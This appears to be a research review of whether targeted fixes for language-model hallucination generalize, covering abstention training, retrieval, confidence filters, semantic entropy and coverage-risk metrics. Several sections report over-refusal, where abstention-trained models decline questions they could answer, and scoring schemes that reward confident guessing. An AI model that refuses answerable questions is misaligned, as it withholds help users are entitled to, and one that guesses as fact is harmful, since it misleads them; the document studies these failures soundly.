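# Do targeted fixes for AI hallucination generalize, or do they move the errors elsewhere?

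## What fabrication is, and how a fix can fail to generalize

A fabrication is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Most people call it a hallucination, and some researchers call it a confabulation. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, fabricate less than they did a few years ago, but they still do it. Developers have devised several narrow fixes, which include training a model to admit ignorance, giving it documents to answer from, and adjusting its internal state while it runs. These fixes usually help on the questions developers tuned them on, but on other questions they may do nothing or make something else worse.

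*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of fabrication. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, and repeats. Its training text contains many sentences in which a date follows "was born on", so after those words a date is very probable. If the text held nothing about the person named, the probability spreads over many dates, and the model produces one of them, often a different one each time. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares this to a person completing "I went out with my friend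 Mr. ___", who can tell that a surname comes next but not which one, and might as well try "Smith". The model's answer is fluent because its form is common in the training text, whether or not its content is true.

### Missing facts, unreachable facts and unanswerable questions

The model may have lacked Kalai's birthday. But a model can also get a question wrong when it has stored the answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question six times with a neutral prompt. They counted a fact as known if the right answer appeared every time and as missing if it never appeared. Then they changed the text around the question. Llama-3.1-8B, which had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be factual and precise. Under the altered prompts, three small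 open models gave wrong answers for between 4% and 24% of the facts counted as known. The rate was highest when the prompt already contained wrong answers to other questions.

Larger models show the same gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. A model may be able to name the club where Oasis played their first gig and still fail when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason before answering. Facts from Wikipedia are a favourable test, though,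 and we can infer little from these percentages about a birthday that appears in one local obituary.

Whether an answer is "stored" is a matter of degree. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined the intermediate layers of small open models. In a substantial fraction of failures, they could detect the first token of the right answer there, even though the model output a different token. When they boosted the right token at the last step, the model usually began its answer with it, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

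Finally, some questions are unanswerable because the fact is unlisted, as a birthday may be, or because the question rests on a false premise or leaves out what it refers to. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, without giving any context (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered with a term from statistics, Claude with an investment fund and DeepSeek with "Perfect Guard Group Buy", whereas a careful person would have asked where the letters came from.

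These cases call for different treatment. When Simhi and colleagues put a plain instruction to be accurate in front of the question, it corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and the prompt, and never more than 3.2% of the errors on missing ones. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing fabrication and found the same split. Their way of telling the two apart is cheap: rephrase the question about ten times, and if any version brings out the right answer, the model had it. (Further rephrasings can only shrink the pile of apparently missing facts, so the count of those is an upper bound.)

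If most errors in the tuning data are failures of recall, a fix that improves recall will appear to work very well on that data but do very little on a subject where the model lacks the facts. Readers can rarely check for this in published scores, because most of the papers that Kim and colleagues audited report a single error rate that doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

### Why models guess

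Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two halves, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Suppose every statement in that text is true. Suppose also that someone uses the finished model to sort statements, half of them valid and half random errors, by counting as valid anything to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

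error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is how often the model errs when it generates text, and the misclassification rate is how often it errs when it sorts statements into valid and erroneous. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For a birthday, their ratio is only 1/364, because one date is right and 364 are wrong. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. So a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones in some area must also generate false ones there. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no such pattern.

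By the same reasoning, the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives a rough minimum for how often a model should fabricate them after pretraining. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses an idea from Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in someone's notebook belong to species noted only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about one in five. Similarly, the share of facts seen once is an estimate of the share never seen.

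Still, a finished product doesn't have to fabricate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looks up a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never does. Post-training, the later stage in which developers turn the raw predictor into an assistant, could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't fully done so because of how people score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit.

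OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost all of the questions, getting 24% of them right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the other 52%, so the older model scores higher on accuracy alone.

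In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this by having four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell for all four, but so did accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected the check, but all four models did better with it under a score that subtracts a point for each error. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

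It is less clear how much of today's fabrication comes from these incentives and how much from lack of knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that the 2025 analysis names both causes but does not separate them empirically. The later experiment shows that common scores favour guessing, but it does not show that they caused any particular model to guess.

### What developers do about it

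Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example prompts paired with the responses its developers want. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from an exact check, as with the final answer to a math problem, or from a second model trained to rate responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes such rating models as fragile and prone to rewarding irrelevant features such as length.

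Abstention training uses either method to make a model decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. Retrieval augmentation fetches documents and adds them to the model's input so that it can answer from them. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

### Where the errors can go

A model can avoid fabrication by refusing every question, so testing a fix also requires checking the questions the model used to answer correctly. Declining a question the model could have answered correctly is called over-refusal, a term also used for declining a harmless request as if it were dangerous. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer using retrieved documents, includes Trust-Align 3B, a small model that its developers had fine-tuned to abstain. Fine-tuning raised its rate of correct abstention from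 35.7% to 89.3%. But the fine-tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and the original model had correctly answered 43.2% of those the fine-tuned model declined. The benchmark differs from the setting Trust-Align was trained for, so these results are not a fair basis for judging the method, but they do help show whether its benefits generalize.

Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models' confidence does not separate their right answers from their wrong ones sharply enough. In their simulation, which assumed a separation typical of published results, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Better scoring rules would change how often a model guesses but would not by themselves sharpen that separation.

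Errors can also turn up in subjects or formats that nobody tested. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn to sound uncertain without recognizing what it doesn't know, for instance by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. That shortcut looks like self-knowledge on a test about obscure people, but it produces needless refusals on a specialist subject the model has learned well. Training labels can also do harm by teaching the model to say "I don't know" about facts it knows.

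A fix can also replace one kind of error with another. Suppose a legal assistant used to invent court cases, and its developers connect it to a database of real ones. It may now cite a real case for something the judges never held. The count of invented cases would fall to zero, but the new error is harder to catch because a quick check would confirm that the case exists. *PRISM* (2026), which scores several kinds of fabrication separately, found a related trade-off between versions of a model. The version tuned to follow instructions did better where sources conflicted and worse at reasoning, and the version tuned for reasoning did roughly the reverse. Those versions reflect whole training recipes, not narrow fixes, so the result is only suggestive of what a targeted fix would do.

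Finally, a fix can affect tasks that have nothing to do with it. Yona and colleagues say that tuning a model to refuse obscure questions often makes it less helpful at reasoning, coding or creative work, and they urge researchers to measure this routinely. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) looked at six fixes for models that describe images. Fabrication scores were tied to how informative the descriptions were, since a model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to invent one. Improvements in those scores did not reliably carry over to broader abilities.

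### Generalization, displacement and plain failure to transfer

Suppose a model fabricates answers to 30 of 100 history questions and 30 of 100 medical questions, and a fix tuned on history lowers the history figure to 10. If the medical figure drops to 15 and the model still answers as many medical questions correctly as before, the fix has generalized, at least to medicine. If the medical figure rises to 40, or stays at 30 while the model refuses 20 medical questions it used to answer correctly, the fix has caused displacement. If the medical answers don't change, the fix has failed to transfer but has not made the medical answers worse.

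All three verdicts depend on a comparison with the same model before the fix. If a chatbot fabricates on 30 of 100 medical questions after the fix, that is evidence of displacement only if it fabricated on fewer before. The comparison also has to account for coverage (the share of questions the model answers), because a model can lower its risk (the share of its answers that are wrong) just by answering fewer questions.

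*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a result that supports generalization. It used reinforcement learning to train a small model to abstain, then tested it on questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India that did not appear in that training. The trained model refused more of the unanswerable questions than the model it started from, and its accuracy on the answerable ones was essentially unchanged. Evidence of generalization needs both results, though this test covered only one niche subject.

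Yona and colleagues cite the clearest case of a fix that simply fails to transfer. Researchers trained models to confess when they had deliberately broken a safety rule. The training worked for that purpose, but it did not lead the models to admit fabrications. Yona and colleagues' explanation is that a model cannot report an error that it does not internally represent as one.

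## Measuring whether a model abstains better or only more often

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly, and someone replaces a random half of the answers with "I don't know". On average, 20 wrong answers and 30 correct ones remain. This halves the number of wrong answers, but it also halves the number of correct ones, and each remaining answer still has a 40% chance of being wrong.

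A test of abstention therefore needs two numbers. If a model faces N questions, answers C of them correctly and W wrongly, and abstains on the rest, then

coverage = (C + W) / N

risk = W / (C + W)

Random withholding cuts coverage from 100% to 50% and leaves risk at 40%.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, which weighed the downside of a classifier's mistakes against the downside of letting it reject an input. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) applied it to question answering in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. In their method, called selective answering, the system produces an answer with a confidence score and abstains if the score is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too, because the system gives answers it is less certain about.

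Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. For the model above, the curve would be flat at 40% if the confidence scores were useless, whereas good scores would make it start near zero and reach 40% only at full coverage. The area under the curve, ∫ r(c) dc, where r(c) is the risk at coverage c, summarizes performance across all thresholds, and a smaller area is better. A developer who can tolerate 5% risk, for example, may care more about the highest coverage that keeps risk within that limit.

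### Why one score is not enough

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. A cautious one answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. A talkative one answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Across all questions, the cautious model is wrong on 0.05% and right on about 5%, while the talkative model is wrong on 8% and right on 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the talkative model might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

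Combining right and wrong answers into one score doesn't solve this, because the score has to give abstention some value. Accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers treats it like a right one, and accuracy minus the share of wrong answers puts it halfway between. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this difference as their main measure in *TruthRL*. A model that never answers scores zero, which beats the many models that get more questions wrong than right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use the same difference in their *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, and acknowledge that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested.

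One of Wei and colleagues' comparisons comes close to that extreme. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 76.7% of questions incorrectly and 7.9% correctly. After R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to express uncertainty, it answered 2.1% incorrectly and 1.4% correctly. Wrong answers fell mainly because the model answered far fewer questions. Coverage dropped from about 85% to 3.5%, and 60% of the remaining answers were wrong. That risk is lower than the original 91%, but still too high for anyone to trust the answers.

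### Three meanings of "hallucination rate"

Researchers use "hallucination rate" for at least three fractions. All have the number of wrong answers as the numerator, but their denominators differ.

Wei and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. Kalai and colleagues do the same in OpenAI's plain-language post, where they equate the error rate with the hallucination rate. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) divide by the number of questions the model answered, which gives risk, and report the refusal rate alongside it. Jackson and colleagues divide by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions and partly correct answers. Artificial Analysis keeps this definition in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of its benchmark. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants that store information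 about patients, uses a similar definition.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models short questions generated from Wikipedia. Their published figures for two of those models give all three rates:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, per 100 questions | 8.7 | 52.6 |
| Wrong answers, per 100 questions | 8.2 | 43.3 |
| Abstentions, per 100 questions | 83.1 | 4.1 |
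| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 8% | 43% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions answered | 48% | 45% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 9% | 91% |

The two models' answers were about equally likely to be wrong. But a report that used the last row would make GPT-4o look ten times worse, even though it answered six times as many questions correctly.

That last fraction is useful because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to give the right one. But its denominator shrinks as the model gets more questions right. A model with 60 right answers, 36 wrong ones and 4 abstentions scores 36/40, or 90%. A model with 30 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 30 abstentions scores 40/70, or 57%, which looks much better even though it gives more wrong answers and half as many right ones. The second model's risk is also higher, at 57% against 37.5%.

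The same arithmetic can make a model look worse when it has improved. If a model with 40 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 20 abstentions learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises from 67% to 80%, even though it has made no new mistakes.

OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini also depends on the denominator. Across all questions, the newer model gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers, but risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, fell less, from 76% to 54%. Because the newer model abstained far more often, the comparison can't show whether o4-mini would have done as well by withholding the half of its answers it was least confident in.

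The same problem arises in code generation. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models refer to software packages that do not exist when writing code. It reports both the share of package references that are invented and the share of all responses that contain an invented package. Declining to write code lowers only the second rate. Refusals ranged from about 1% of responses for one model to 32% for another, so part of any gap between models on that rate may come from how often they wrote code at all.

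### Confidence scores and semantic entropy

How well selective answering works depends on its confidence score. The simplest score is the average log-probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. This score can be too low when the model is sure of a fact but divides its probability among several ways of phrasing it. Another method, called P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the reply "True" as the score.

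Semantic entropy looks instead at whether repeated answers agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing, putting two answers together if each implied the other. In its simplest form, the score is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the sampled answers in group k. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, however differently the model words them. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. The system withholds its answer when the entropy is too high.

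When Farquhar and colleagues repeatedly asked a Llama 2 model which country has fado as its national music, every sampled answer was Portugal. When they asked what the stard10 protein does, the samples described unrelated functions, and the answer the model had given was wrong. Kalai and colleagues used a cruder version of this check, in which models answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed.

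Semantic entropy was better at identifying wrong answers than the alternatives tested. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The equivalent figure was 70% for P(True) and 69% for a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

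However, semantic entropy can miss a common misconception that a model has learned, because the model may repeat it in every sample, making the entropy zero. The method can also group answers too finely. In one case, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and flagged a correct answer as a likely fabrication. Sampling ten extra answers to each question also takes a lot of computation, whereas a probe adds almost none once someone has collected labelled answers and fitted it.

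### Better answers or better abstention?

Abstention training builds the decision to abstain into the model, so a trained model has one coverage and one risk, a single point on the graph, while a filter with an adjustable threshold traces a curve. Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods at matched coverage. If the trained model answers 73% of the questions, they set the filter's threshold to let through 73% too, and then see which set of answers contains fewer errors.

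At a fixed coverage, risk can fall for only two reasons: the model produces fewer wrong answers, or it withholds more of the wrong ones in place of right ones. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here c is coverage, and r₀ is the share of questions the starting model gets wrong when it answers everything. If all of those errors remained among the answers given, the risk would be r₀/c.

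G_ans measures answering ability. It is the number of wrong answers the method makes right, minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures distinguishing ability, the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong. The remaining share, 1 − G_dis, consists of over-refusals, which are questions the starting model would have got right. The factor (1 − c)/c only changes the denominator from the number of withheld questions to the number of answered ones.

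For the earlier model with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, r₀/c is 80% at 50% coverage. Random withholding has a distinguishing ability of 40% and an answering ability of zero, which leaves a risk of 40%. A filter that withholds 35 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones has a distinguishing ability of 70%, which lowers the risk to 10%. A training method could reach the same 10% by correcting five wrong answers (an answering ability of 10%) and withholding 30 wrong and 20 right ones (a distinguishing ability of 60%), even though it was worse than the filter at choosing which answers to withhold.

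Zhang and colleagues tested three abstention methods, R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, on three open models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. TruthRL rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones more than abstentions. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the credit for abstaining as training proceeds. The researchers trained each model with each method on questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions, which collects real Google queries, using each question set separately. In each comparison, all three methods used the same starting model and training questions. A separate model graded the test answers, and its grades matched human ones in 91% of a sample of 300.

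The first comparison was between TruthRL and filters on the starting model, which had received no further training. Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the starting model would have answered 84.3% incorrectly, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. The figure was 84.6% for the semantic-entropy filter at the same coverage, but 74.8% for P(True) and only 59.5% for token probability. So TruthRL seems far better than a weak filter at choosing when to abstain, but no better than a strong one.

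TruthRL still had the lower risk, by about four points on average, because it answered better. Its answering ability score was positive in all nine combinations and averaged 5.1%, while a filter scores zero because it doesn't change the answers.

This suggested that a model trained only to be accurate, with a filter added afterwards, might do just as well. Zhang and colleagues trained the models with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. They then fitted a probe to each trained model and used the probe's predictions as the confidence score. For each row, the table gives the mean risk over the nine combinations at the coverage of the method in the left-hand column. The TruthRL row averages three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

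| Abstention method | Its own risk | Starting model with semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 23.61% | 20.86% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 24.63% | 22.55% |
| TruthRL | 27.45% | 31.22% | 25.96% |

Accuracy training followed by a probe had a lower mean risk than R-Tuning (by 8.1 points), UCPO (by 9.4) and TruthRL (by 1.5). The results are more damaging for R-Tuning and UCPO, because even a filter on a model with no new training beat R-Tuning by more than five points and UCPO by more than seven.

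The evidence for an advantage over TruthRL is much weaker. Accuracy training with a probe won 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average advantage comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where its risk was 5.1 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher. Its practical advantage is that a developer can change its coverage by moving the threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even after retraining with different rewards.

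Abstention training may also have a benefit that the main comparison misses. In a further test on Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues used a probe to remove the least confident answers from a model trained with TruthRL. On PopQA and Natural Questions, this combination sometimes beat accuracy training with a probe when coverage was low. That could matter for an application that only needs to answer the few questions it is most likely to get right.

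Accuracy training often made the models' confidence signals less informative, especially in Llama, where semantic entropy became noticeably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to each trained model.

### Reading older claims of success

Wei and colleagues report that TruthRL cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions for a Llama model that answered from retrieved documents. They attribute the improvement to better recognition of questions the model cannot answer. But right answers also rose, from 48.8% to 56.6%, and abstaining cannot add right answers, so some of the gain must have come from answering better. Zhang and colleagues did not test models with retrieved documents, but their results give good reason to doubt that the rest of the gain required abstention training. A strong filter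 on the original model might have withheld answers to much the same questions.

A lower share of wrong answers can mean that a model answers better, that it chooses better what to decline, or only that it declines more. Earlier papers on abstention training typically report a single score, which can't distinguish between these. If a paper gives the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, readers can calculate coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). A new method with higher coverage and lower risk than the old one is better on that test. If both have fallen, the new method should be compared with the old model filtered to the same coverage. If its risk is no lower than the filtered model's, it has reduced risk through needless refusals.

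Zhang and colleagues tested a narrow range of models and questions. The models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading products, and the questions are short, factual and answered from memory. The researchers excluded a question if any of the compared methods gave an unusable response to it. They also trained the models and fitted the probes separately for each question set, so the probes' strong results come from questions much like the ones used to fit them.

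Matched coverage also avoids the problem of choosing a confidence threshold in advance. To match a coverage of 73%, a researcher can rank all the test answers by confidence and keep the top 73%, but a deployed system needs a threshold before the questions arrive. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) treats the central problem of calibration as finding the threshold that keeps risk under a set limit while allowing as many answers as possible.

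Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested such a threshold on new questions in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. Their scoring rule sets a required confidence τ and gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one, and 0 for an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − τ, so answering is better than abstaining only if p is greater than τ. The average score over the whole test is coverage × (1 − risk − τ). At τ = 0.65, a system therefore has to keep its risk below 35% to score higher than it would by always abstaining.

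One study used 2,000 trivia questions to train a separate selector to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answers were correct, and compared it with a P(True) filter. On new TriviaQA questions, with the threshold τ set at 0.65, both let through about 40% of answers, but 16.2% of those the selector let through were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. Across this threshold and a stricter one of 0.85, the selector let through an average of 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of all the answers it let through were wrong, compared with 23.0%.

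The selector, applied unchanged to NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the P(True) filter did, but its thresholds no longer corresponded to the same risk as on trivia. Its risk was 45.7% at τ = 0.65 and 33.8% at τ = 0.85, where it needed to stay below 15%. On average, it scored lower than a system that never answers. Strict grading accounts for part of this, since the test accepted only answers that matched a reference list. After a reviewer restored some of the correct answers that the matching had rejected, the score was still slightly negative, but too close to zero to distinguish from always abstaining.

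## Training models to say "I don't know"

Developers can train a model to abstain by fine-tuning it on examples where the response is "I don't know" or by rewarding it for abstaining during reinforcement learning. Both approaches depend on knowing which questions the model can answer, and these questions differ between models and change during training.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own mistakes

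Much of the later work starts from R-Tuning. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because it pairs every question with the right answer whether or not the model knows anything about the subject. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set once.
2. Compare each answer with the reference answer.
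3. Write a new training example for each question. It contains the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

The trained model answers, then states whether it is sure, and a developer can count "unsure" as an abstention. A simpler variant replaces the reference answer in the training data with "I don't know" for each question the model got wrong. Later papers often test this variant under the original method's name, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies it to models that answer from retrieved documents.

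Zhang, Diao and colleagues compared their method, R-Tuning, with ordinary fine-tuning on three models and two datasets, ParaRel (fill-in-the-blank facts) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). They used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is high when the answers a model is most confident in are the right ones. On the subjects the models had been trained on, R-Tuning scored higher in all six comparisons, but by less than a point in five of them. The exception was the largest model on MMLU, which scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning.

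The method also reduces the number of right answers. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that the "I don't know" variant lowered the share of questions a model answered correctly from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions. Both figures would have stayed the same if the model had declined only the questions it would have got wrong. They attribute the drop to two faults in the labels.

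One problem is that the labels are noisy near the edge of what the model knows. R-Tuning asks each question once, so a question the model would get right six times out of ten has a 40% chance of being marked as unknown. Similar questions can also get opposite labels. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a model correctly answers "Chicago" when asked which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport, but wrongly gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport. Training then pushes the model to answer the first question and decline the second, but its internal representations of the two are very similar, so it may end up declining both.

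The labels can also become wrong during training. A model may at first give the wrong number when asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United", then start to give the right one partway through training. The question's label is still "I don't know", so further training discourages the right answer. To see how common this is, Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability it gave the right option rose for 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 50%. That figure includes even tiny rises, so the share of questions the model learned to answer could be much lower.

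Their method, CRaFT, deals with both faults by leaving questions out. If the brief fine-tuning makes the right answer to an unknown question more likely, they drop the question, because its "I don't know" label would probably become wrong during training. They then rank the remaining questions by the model's certainty, keep the known questions on which it is most certain, and attach "I don't know" to the unknown questions on which it is least certain. This widens the gap between the two groups, but it also tends to remove confident mistakes from the training data. A confidence filter would miss those mistakes too.

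The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on the two datasets it trained on, per 100 questions.

| | MMLU: right | wrong | declined | TriviaQA: right | wrong | declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" variant of R-Tuning | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-refusal, but it declined more questions than the simpler method and gave fewer right answers. This also happened with Llama 2 7B on both datasets. The answers CRaFT did give were more reliable, and on MMLU the share of Llama 3's answers that were wrong fell from 25% to 15%. The model gave 12.0 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 10.6 fewer right ones.

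Whether that is a good trade depends on the score. Theirs is

score = right − wrong × (right before training / wrong before training)

For Llama 3 on MMLU, each wrong answer cancels about two right ones in the score, which CRaFT raises from 20.4 to 34.0. If each wrong answer canceled only one right answer, CRaFT would raise the score from 42.3 to 43.7.

### Training without reference answers

R-Tuning needs a reference answer to every training question. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried a version that sorts the questions without references. They asked the model each question ten times, measured how much its answers varied, and marked the half with the most varied answers as unsure. Fixing the share at half is crude, because a model that can answer 80 questions out of 100 will have at least 30 of those 80 marked unsure.

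*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) trained models on ParaRel with each of the two versions, then tested them on the same dataset. Qwen2.5-7B answered 44.1% of the questions correctly before training, 31.8% after R-Tuning, and 21.3% after the version that sorts by variation. Llama 3 8B fell from 48.8% to 40.5% with either version.

An and Xu's own method uses reinforcement learning. The model gives ten answers to a question and labels each one "sure" or "unsure". An answer earns a reward if it is labeled sure and at least half of the ten agree with it in meaning, or if it is labeled unsure and fewer than half agree. Like semantic entropy, agreement alone misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. A model could collect this reward by repeating the same wrong answer ten times and labeling it sure, so An and Xu added a reward for correct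 answers, which again requires reference answers.

With both rewards, the newer method raised the share of correct answers on ParaRel, the training task, from 48.8% to 59.4% for Llama and from 44.1% to 51.9% for Qwen. But R-Tuning was better at identifying the questions the original model had got wrong. On a measure combining how many of those questions a model declined with how many of its abstentions were warranted, R-Tuning scored 79.6 with Llama and 86.4 with Qwen, while the newer method scored 67.1 and 72.9. The newer method's gain on this task therefore came from answering better.

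### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning has an advantage over fixed labels because it scores the responses that the model gives at each stage of training. TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model produces a group of responses to each question, and a second model grades them. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then converts each reward into an advantage:

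advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the other responses in a group are all wrong, abstentions have a positive advantage, and the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions. If the others are all right, abstentions have a negative advantage and become less likely. When Wei and colleagues instead gave both abstentions and wrong answers −1, the model soon almost stopped abstaining.

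They trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and compared TruthRL with the "I don't know" variant of R-Tuning. Their counts of right and wrong answers without retrieved documents give these figures for coverage and risk:

| | Qwen2.5-7B: coverage | risk | Llama-3.1-8B: coverage | risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79% | 61% | 85% | 53% |
| R-Tuning | 36% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
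| TruthRL | 34% | 26% | 55% | 30% |

After R-Tuning, Qwen answered fewer than half as many questions as before, but its answers were hardly more reliable. Withholding answers at random would have worked about as well. Llama also answered fewer questions, and a larger share of its answers were wrong. When models trained with TruthRL gave an answer, it was wrong far less often than with R-Tuning, and Qwen answered almost the same number of questions under both methods. A comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, which matches the share of questions answered, suggests that TruthRL's advantage came partly from better answers.

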